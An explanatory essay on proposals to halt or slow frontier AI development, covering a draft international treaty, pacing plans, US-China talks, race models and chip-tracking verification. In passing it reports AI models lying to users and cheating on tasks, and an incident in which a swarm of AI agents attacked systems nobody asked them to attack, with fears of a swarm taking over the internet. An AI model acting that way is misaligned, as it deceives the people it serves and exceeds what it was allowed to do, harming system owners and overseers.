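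This is why the treaty would restrict research. If algorithms stop improving, the thresholds can stay where they are. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut the effort spent on the most advanced AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its former pace, the limit would last about 42 years instead of four. If the pace only halved, because the first tenth of the effort produces much of the progress, the limit would last eight years. The plan may need to hold for decades, and nobody has good evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

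### The case for a halt

The argument for a treaty of this kind has four premises:

1. Developers will not solve alignment before they are able to build superintelligence.
2. If anyone builds it before then, the likely result is a catastrophe, whoever the builder is.
3. Governments can enforce a halt everywhere.
4. They can end the halt safely, without its collapsing first.

Scher and colleagues reject milder plans because they think developers are far from solving alignment. Their reason is that nobody programs a modern AI's behaviour directly. Training adjusts billions of numbers or more, and no one can read an AI's goals from the result. Developers still cannot stop their models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, which ought to be much easier problems.

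The best objection to a long halt is that AI could do the alignment research. A pause of a few months might then be enough, if the laboratories used it to put their best systems to work on the problem. Scher and colleagues allow that this might succeed if companies were far more careful than they are now, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble", because an early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem and one strong enough may already be misaligned. These are good reasons to doubt the plan, but they don't show that alignment needs decades. Scher and colleagues say only that governments should prepare for a long halt in case it does.

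The treaty's proponents start from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They do not need a claim that strong, because they say a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if somebody builds AI that outperforms people at every task, and the rest gave a lower figure. Someone who accepts the danger may still doubt that a treaty is the right response. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, laid out the book's reasoning as a structure of claims. They found much less argument that a treaty is the best response, and is needed now, than that the danger is real.

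### Lost benefits and the right moment

Scher and colleagues note that regulators routinely act against risks hundreds of times smaller than a 10% risk of extinction. Unlike a halt to AI, though, nuclear regulation does not usually mean giving up a possible cure for most diseases. About 60 million people die each year, and a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Suppose, very generously, that an aligned superintelligence would end all death from illness and age. A halt that removed the whole risk would then lead to more deaths among people now living than it prevented if it lasted longer than about 13 years. If superintelligence prevented only a fifth of deaths, the break-even point would be about 67 years.

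Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept a much longer halt, since extinction would prevent all of them from existing. The calculation is still a problem for a plan that may last decades and is justified by the 10% figure. It is much less of a problem for someone who accepts the book's claim that disaster is nearly certain, because that makes the expected deaths from going ahead about ten times higher. Scher and colleagues' proposal reduces the loss by letting people keep existing AI and develop specialised systems, which might provide a good part of the medical benefit.

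Critics also ask why governments shouldn't wait until AI is visibly dangerous. Scher and colleagues answer that no one can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that waiting makes enforcement harder because chips spread and governments may build secret data centres. They add that a halt has to come before AI can do much AI research itself. After that, inspectors would need to check how people use existing models as well as whether anyone is training new ones, which would be far more intrusive.

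In August 2025 they judged that existing systems were not obviously capable enough to raise this problem. By June 2026 Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a small hidden cluster could run a team of artificial researchers. By their reasoning, a treaty written today would need stricter controls than the 2025 draft contains.

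### Policing research

Satellites can see the buildings where large training runs happen, but developing a new algorithm may take very little equipment. According to an analysis that Scher reports, researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

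Governments would therefore have to watch people. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, stings, lie detectors and software that records what researchers do at work. The number of people to watch is manageable, probably in the tens of thousands, because few have the skills to advance the most capable AI. A secret group would also need a big cluster sooner or later to test its results, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. The need for a cluster is more reassuring than the small number of people, since inspectors can find big clusters.

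Scher also warns that governments could use the same methods for political repression and to suppress legitimate research. A rule against making general-purpose AI more efficient is hard to write narrowly, because a better method for training a medical model may work for every other model too. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they take no pleasure in proposing it. They argue that the halt would fail within years without the restriction, and the threshold calculation supports this.

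### Tyranny and war

Many people fear that a body strong enough to stop AI everywhere could be used for other ends. *New Report: Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk?* (2023) describes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that humanity would probably perish by the end of the century unless one government controlled all the major weapons. Russell was wrong, and a world government might have created existential dangers of its own. One failed forecast about another technology is weak evidence, and the MIRI draft would leave national governments in place. But it would give the United States and China extraordinary power over the rest. Those two could amend the agreement between themselves, while other members could make recommendations but not vote.

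Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries far more risk of tyranny than a halt would, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. Two of them, Barnett and Scher, had been less confident a few months earlier. They rated the danger of lasting tyranny as "mid" both under a halt and if companies carried on with little regulation, and rated it higher only for a race by the American government. They still preferred a halt overall because they rated its risks of loss of control, misuse and war as "low".

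The low rating for war is questionable because the later draft authorises air strikes. Scher and colleagues explain that other treaties leave the threat of force implicit, and that stating it openly deters violators and lets the agreement limit when force is used. The draft allows strikes only as a last resort, requires the attacker to publish its reasons, and commits members not to retaliate. The precedents they cite include the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

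Those precedents involve powerful states attacking a country that had no nuclear weapons, so they are little guide to what would happen if the violator were China or the United States. A government that had promised not to retaliate would find it hard to keep that promise while foreign missiles were falling on its data centres, and a country outside the agreement would not have made the promise at all. The Council would not be much of a check either, since a government that had launched an improper strike could veto any finding against itself. Force could probably stop a small country, but between the two founding members the agreement depends on both continuing to believe that superintelligence would endanger them, and on each being able to see that the other is keeping its word.

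### Ending a halt

Critics of a pause often raise the "hardware overhang", the computing power that builds up while large training runs are banned. Under the MIRI draft, factories would keep making chips because people would still be running existing AI. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year during a five-year halt, developers would end the halt with 32 times as much computing power as they had at the start, and several years of improvements could arrive in one jump. Society would then have less time to notice problems in each new generation of AI than it would have had without a halt.

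The draft has two defences, the cap on chip production and the ban on research into better chips. Governments could also raise the training limit in small steps, as Finke assumes they would, to spread the jump over several years. These measures would probably be enough if the halt ended by agreement. If the halt broke down, a government with large data centres could start a huge training run within days. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pact of this kind lasts only if each government could still respond in time after the other secretly moved ahead. A growing stock of chips would leave less time to respond.

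Scher and colleagues considered the drastic alternative of dismantling the chips and the factories. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give everyone else time to intervene. They decided against it to keep the benefits of existing AI. Preserving more useful computing weakens the objection about lost benefits but strengthens the one about overhang, because somebody could then break the treaty faster.

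To end the halt in an orderly way, governments also need a test for when it is safe to resume. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions: an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, expert consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. All of these are matters of judgement, and either government could use its veto to prolong the halt after the danger had passed. A country behind in AI would have an obvious motive to do so.

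Finke examined eight earlier agreements, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none specified an achievement that would end it. They provide for withdrawal instead. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness scored highest on accuracy, which is how well a condition tracks the real danger, but it has little precedent and is hard to measure. A fixed time limit has plenty of precedent and is easy to verify, but it would expire whether or not AI had become safe, and companies could spend the time preparing to race afterward.

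Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, which would then need the members' approval. If the members could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, so a deadlock would keep the ban in place, while under Finke's plan a deadlock would eventually lift it. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will prefer the MIRI draft, and people more worried about a permanent ban or a lasting partnership of two powerful governments will prefer Finke's plan. Governments may be more willing to sign a treaty that expires, but at recent rates of progress an unchanged training limit would stop working in a little under five years.

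## Slowing development while safeguards catch up

Slowing, or "pacing", AI development limits only its speed, whereas a halt limits what anyone may build. Under pacing, developers could eventually build AI of any ability, provided they first learned to make it safe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes a plan of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

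A small example shows why the rate of development matters. Suppose capability and safeguards are level today, and capability grows by 10 units a year while safeguards grow by 6. (Nobody can measure either in such units.) After five years, capability is 20 units ahead. If developers pause for the first year and then return to full speed, the gap after five years is still 10 units and growing. If they slow capability growth to 6 units a year, no gap opens, and capability still grows by 30 units over the five years.

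The example assumes that capability grows at a constant rate. If that rate instead doubled every year, a rule that halved it would only return developers to the previous year's pace. The rule would then have to set a maximum rate rather than a percentage of the rate companies would otherwise have reached.

### What extra time has to buy

Slowing development helps only if developers can use the extra time to improve safeguards. The example assumed that safeguards would still grow by 6 units a year after capability slowed down. But safeguards might slow down too if researchers need new models to study or better AI to help them. If safeguards grew by only 4 units a year, they would again fall behind, by 2 units a year.

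The timing of a slowdown also matters. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for a pause. In Amodei's view, the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little about alignment by studying them. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for research and believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

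This is a good argument for slowing down now rather than in 2023, but it supports a halt almost as well. If existing models can keep alignment researchers busy for years, the field does not need more capable ones yet. A defender of pacing can answer that each generation fails in new ways, so people who study only today's models will be unprepared for the next generation. But Amodei's main reasons for continuing are the good that AI could do, above all in medicine, and the danger of leaving the technology to authoritarian governments. Someone who gives those reasons less weight could accept everything Amodei writes about alignment and still prefer a halt.

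Finally, slowing down works only if the developers who do it don't lose to those who carry on. A careful company that falls behind has less influence over the most capable AI, and a country that falls behind may fear for its security. Most disagreement about pacing concerns this condition.

### The laboratories' change of position in 2026

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the leading AI laboratory Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and develops its own successor. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says the essay called for a slowdown and raised the possibility of a pause, while stressing that AI could not yet improve itself in this way. The pause would depend on developers coordinating it and verifying that everyone was keeping to it.

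In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Their only request was that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Like Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, this effort would build the ability to slow down without committing anyone to use it, so a person could sign without believing that AI was already moving too fast.

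The signatories' personal comments show that the wording was broad enough to accommodate different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that companies must coordinate to slow it if humanity is to survive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote only of a "possible need" for coordination, and wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wanted time to understand how AI was changing society. They might disagree sharply about when to use the tools and who should make that decision.

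Amodei's essay followed in September and went further, because it called for an actual slowdown. Amodei gave two reasons. AI's growing part in AI research had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

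1. Embedded evaluators. Each leading company gives outsiders, such as the evaluation group METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in a similar way.
2. Democratic coordination. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law requires it.
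3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and other industry leaders also agreed that development needed to slow. Shortly before, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that AI threatened humanity.

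Embedded evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to a limit on the pace of development, but they do not slow development by themselves. The limit would come from the second and third steps, which no single company can carry out. In mid-September those two steps were still proposals, and OpenAI's promise of access was a statement on social media. The same report noted that OpenAI was postponing its initial public offering until at least the following year while it continued its safety work. The delay may relieve some pressure from investors, but it does not commit OpenAI to training models more slowly.

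### A treaty with a trigger

A pacing agreement needs a rule for when developers must slow down. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals researchers had made since 2023 and suggested a "conditional" treaty, which would require strict oversight of development that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft, and how the company makes decisions. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI, would supervise the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

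Companies could legally cross the limit, which the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid, but doing so would trigger inspections. They could keep building larger models as long as they passed. A government that doubts the danger could sign this agreement more easily than the treaty, because it would give up little unless the inspectors found something alarming.

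This design fails if the trigger comes too late. An audit may happen after a company has already built something dangerous, and a threshold in computing power becomes a less reliable measure of danger as algorithms improve, just as it does under a halt. The institutes would also have to agree on what counts as unacceptable and stop a national champion in the middle of an expensive project. A government that wanted the project to continue would probably put heavy pressure on its own institute.

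### What governments agreed

Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments made the dialogue permanent and agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese State Council calls it an AI dialogue. In both texts, the governments say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and they promise another exchange by the end of November.

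Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what kind of incident would be serious enough for an alert. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that it was still unclear in mid-November who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning. A channel can still be useful without those details. If an escaped AI in one country attacked networks in the other, a quick message might keep the second government from mistaking the accident for an act of war, though it wouldn't slow the work that caused the accident.

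*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue between the two countries includes no commitment to slow AI development.

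It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and Trump and Xi's summit in Shenzhen two days later may have replaced it. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety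 Coordination* (2026).

Amodei's essay ranks possible agreements between rival powers by difficulty. The most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Compulsory testing before release is harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself is harder still. The understanding on military decisions resembles the easiest kind, since it concerns how armies use AI and not how fast anyone builds it. Sharing test methods would be a step towards compulsory testing. Neither government has offered a speed limit, although Amodei's period of 6 to 12 months ends between March and September 2027.

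On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The two leading powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

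None of these measures obliges anyone to develop AI more slowly. The Paris Call is a declaration, the Secretary-General cannot make law for member states, and the published terms of the American and Chinese agreement do not require anyone to report an incident or delay a model. The measures do show that governments had become more willing to discuss the danger. The main obstacle in late 2026 was President Trump. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could "control or stifle" AI, as EconoTimes paraphrased the speech. Xi's support for shared rules is limited evidence of restraint, because China is behind and has much to gain if the United States slows down.

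### Competition law and money

Felstead warns that antitrust law might prevent laboratories from agreeing to pause. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks much like one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled. A concern for safety may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that it could ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering endangered the public.

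Competition law restricts agreements between companies, so any company may slow down or admit evaluators by itself. Companies may also lobby together for regulation, as the July signatories did in effect, and a government can require all of them to slow down. Congress could exempt an agreement from the law. The Justice Department could also say in advance that it would not challenge a particular plan, though private parties might still sue. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. That is true of its own precautions but probably not of a speed limit shared with competitors. Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private pact, but not to slowing development in general if the American government is willing to help.

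Laboratories also have strong commercial reasons not to slow down. ABC News noted that competition had driven much of the recent progress, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for share sales that could break records. The usual reply is that a company loses customers only if it slows down alone. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei argues that developers could pace themselves without giving up commercial advantage.

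That reply works better for the leading companies. A company in third place wants to overtake its rivals, and equal slowing would keep it third. Rules written by today's leaders could also be expensive for newcomers to follow. Amodei acknowledges that opponents have accused Anthropic of wanting regulation for this reason. The charge is a good reason for somebody other than the leading laboratories to set the pace, though it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. It is also a reason to give more weight to actions that require some sacrifice, such as letting outsiders watch a training run, than to public agreement that AI should slow down, which requires almost none.

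### Letting others catch up

A simple calculation shows how much time a group of developers can gain without its rivals' help. Suppose the group is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $s$ of its usual speed, while the rival continues as before. The rival gains $1-s$ months of progress every month and catches up after

$$T = \frac{L}{1-s}\ \text{months}.$$

By then the group has given up $(1-s)\,T = L$ months of progress, so the total delay equals its original lead however much it slows down. With a six-month lead, a group working at half speed stays ahead for a year and one working at 90% speed stays ahead for five years, but both delay development by six months in total. Once the lead is gone, the rival decides when the next dangerous system arrives.

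Scher and colleagues estimate that the American lead over the nearest Chinese company is also six months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If the six-month estimate is still roughly right, an agreement among democracies could provide that much time only if the lead grew or China slowed somewhat.

The calculation assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leaders', which is too pessimistic if the rival learns from their models and published research. Suppose dangerous AI is 18 months away for the leaders and 24 months away for the rival. If the leaders' slowdown left the rival with less to copy and cut its speed by a fifth, the rival would need 30 months. The leaders could then spread their 18 months of work over 30 months, delaying dangerous AI by a year instead of six months. How much Chinese laboratories depend on American ones is therefore important to the second step of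 Amodei's plan.

Export controls on chips could lengthen the lead. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips, and in the week of the Shenzhen summit the Commerce Department further restricted sales to China and the renting of computing power abroad. These restrictions also make the third step harder, because a government that believes its rival is using safety to hold it back has less reason to agree to a common pace. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit took place amid fresh friction over the restrictions.

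Amodei argues that two rivals would each lose little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving both sides able to deter an attack. The comparison supports a limit only if both countries accept it and each can measure the other's progress, as it could count missiles.

### Wasting the time

A company could obey a limit on the pace of development and spend the extra months improving its products, building more data centres, or preparing to speed up when the limit ended. Amodei accepts that slowing development would be pointless if companies didn't use the time well. The embedded evaluators are meant to help because they can see what a company's researchers are working on, as well as how long they wait.

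Even diligent research may not make models safe on schedule. If a pacing rule sets a fixed period between models, a company can release the next one when the period ends, whether or not anyone has learned to control it. If the rule instead requires evidence of safety, the company has to wait until research produces that evidence. If alignment takes decades, as supporters of a long halt fear, this second kind of rule would in practice be a halt, because the company could not release anything more capable in that time.

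## Whether rivals would hold back, and could check each other

An agreement between rival governments to halt or slow their AI industries can last only if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it, and if each can check what the other is doing. The two conditions are connected, because a government that expects to catch cheating early has less to fear from holding back.

### Trading safety for speed

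*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which taking precautions slows a team down. Each team has a capability between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, regardless of the precautions the losers took.

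A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time, when laboratories knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All $n$ teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Its own win is worth $s$ to it and a rival's win is worth $s(1-e)$, so the difference is $se$ and the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cost is the added risk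 of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to $\varepsilon/n$. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{ne}\right).$$

With $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle on 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. None of the teams wants this outcome. With two teams, if both took full precautions, each would have a 50% chance of a safe win instead of 25%, but either could then gain by being slightly less careful than the other. Halving the enmity would raise the safety level to 1 for two teams and 0.4 for five. A larger $\mu$ also makes teams safer, because skill then matters more relative to recklessness.

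The model's oddest result is that openness can increase the danger. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes only as much care as it can without letting the second team overtake it. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, and the best two of five differ by a sixth. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is therefore 67% for two teams and 83% for five, higher than when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Adding teams increases the danger in both cases, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then neglect safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

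This complicates arms control, because inspectors would reveal how far each side has got. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The teams in their model cannot sign an agreement, so the result applies best after a pact has collapsed, when both sides still know a lot about each other.

### When a pause pays

In that model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at the highest level of enmity. A government that would much rather lose the race than see humanity go extinct doesn't fit. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* removes this limit. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the result, a figure the paper bases on expert surveys. A pausing state takes no such risk but is less likely to win. Four variables determine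 what each state should do:

- the capability gap, which is how far one state leads the other;
- the winner's advantage $W$, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing and 0 that it does as well as the winner;
- the cost $C$ of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- the technological uncertainty $\sigma$, which is high when a lead or a sprint does little to decide who wins.

Take two equal states with $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$. A state that races while the other pauses then wins about 82% of the time. The model's formulas give these expected payoffs for one state at three different costs of losing control:

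| This state | Its rival | $C=1$ | $C=4$ | $C=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

At $C=1$ the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). Both therefore race, although both would have done better if both had paused. Trust doesn't help, because even a government that is certain its rival has paused does better by racing.

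At $C=4$ each side does best by matching its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. This is called a trust or assurance game. Mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it, but so is a mutual race. For these equal states, the trust game holds when $C$ is between about 1.6 and 8.9. At $C=10$ pausing is better whatever the rival does. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also see the race as a trust dilemma in their "Manhattan trap" argument about national AI projects.

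The more a government fears losing control, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will pause too. At $C=2$ it should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 79% likely to do so, while at $C=4$ a 31% chance is enough. The threshold of 1.6 falls to about 0.8 if $\sigma$ doubles to 0.2, or if the winner's advantage drops to 0.7.

An unequal race is harder to stop. At a cost of $C=3$, equal states would be in a trust game. But if the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both pause, it prefers to pause whatever its rival does, while the trailing state prefers to race because sprinting is its only real chance of winning. The paper calls this situation "Subversion". It is a reason to examine the trailing country's motives most closely.

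These results depend heavily on the 15%. If a government put the risk of racing at 1% and expected the same gain in speed, $C$ would have to reach about 38 before it preferred to match a rival's pause. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous the technology is can therefore be playing different games. The model leaves out such disagreement, since both of its states face the same known cost.

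The model also assumes that a pause ends with someone building superintelligence safely, because the payoff of 0.50 for mutual restraint comes from an even chance of winning safely later. A halt that lasted for decades might be worth less to a government that wants the technology soon. The paper acknowledges several other simplifications: there are only two states, each acts as a single person would, they choose once, and the race stops when one of them succeeds. Real governments face elections and corporate lobbying, and can change their decisions from month to month.

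The paper expresses hope that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful than they once thought. It cites opinion polls, the national AI safety institutes, and an executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in 2023. The polls are some evidence of public concern, but President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025 and Trump opposed global rules in late 2026, both of which weaken the case that governments are becoming more concerned.

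### How good the checks must be

In a trust game, inspections supply the missing confidence. They can also hold an agreement together in a prisoner's dilemma, if a government that discovers cheating resumes its own work in time. At $C=1$, a state that cheats without being noticed gets 0.57. If its rival finds out at once and starts racing too, the cheat gets only 0.28. Honesty pays 0.50, so cheating is a bad bet when the chance of detection exceeds

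$$\frac{0.572-0.500}{0.572-0.275} \approx 24\%.$$

Imperfect checks can therefore be good enough. But the example assumes that cheating is detected before the cheat has gained anything. If inspectors took a year to discover a secret project, the chance of detection would have to be much higher, and if the project had already succeeded by then, even certain detection would not be enough.

Most proposals would check how a country uses its computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, governments can deny advanced chips to buyers, and the number of operations can be measured. Algorithms and data are far easier to copy and hide. Also, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation.

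*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that a developer has described its declared work accurately, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will choose whichever part inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden data centres, the system's detection rate against a cheat is 30%.

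The methods differ greatly in how ready they are:

| Method | State at the end of 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls and trade records | In use | Exporting countries run them for their own purposes |
| Software that checks a chip's location | In use on some Nvidia chips | Gives leads, not proof of what a chip is doing |
| International chip register | Proposal | Needs every major chip maker |
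| Inspection of declared sites | Feasible now, but no AI treaty requires it | Takes many people and misses hidden sites |
| Monitoring built into chips | Basic features exist; versions fit for a treaty do not | Years of development and replacement |
| Network taps and sensors attached to chips | Prototypes | Cover only declared equipment |
| Site power meters and satellite images | In use for other purposes | Cannot identify the computing job |
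| Intelligence agencies | In use | Hard for third parties to confirm the findings |
| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Feasible now | Depend on how loyal insiders are |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised by some companies | Cover only laboratories that let them in |

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because secret data centres may be hard to find. A full register would identify every advanced chip and record its history from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari thinks engineers could build a register without new basic research. Governments can already look for suspicious shipments in customs data.

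A register also needs a way to confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is. The most practical method measures how quickly the chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 600 kilometres away. A slow answer is weaker evidence of the chip's location, since network delays may be the cause.

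Ansari reports an estimate that setting up and running a worldwide network of several dozen servers for this would cost under $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, is more cautious and calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It concludes that the method would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but has significant shortcomings, and it recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads.

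American politicians have been moving towards location checks on chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some way of tracking where advanced chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

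Nvidia's later behaviour supports Foster's account. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company began requiring newer cloud providers outside the United States to run its location software, which already covered more than 100,000 chips. Three days later Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. Committee members want the bills included in the year-end defence package. The Chip Security Act had not become law by mid-November.

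At a hundred thousand chips, the system is no longer a laboratory demonstration. But Baker and colleagues noted that a single leading developer's projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. The system also reports to an American company that enforces American export rules, so China is unlikely to accept it as neutral. It doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies make themselves.

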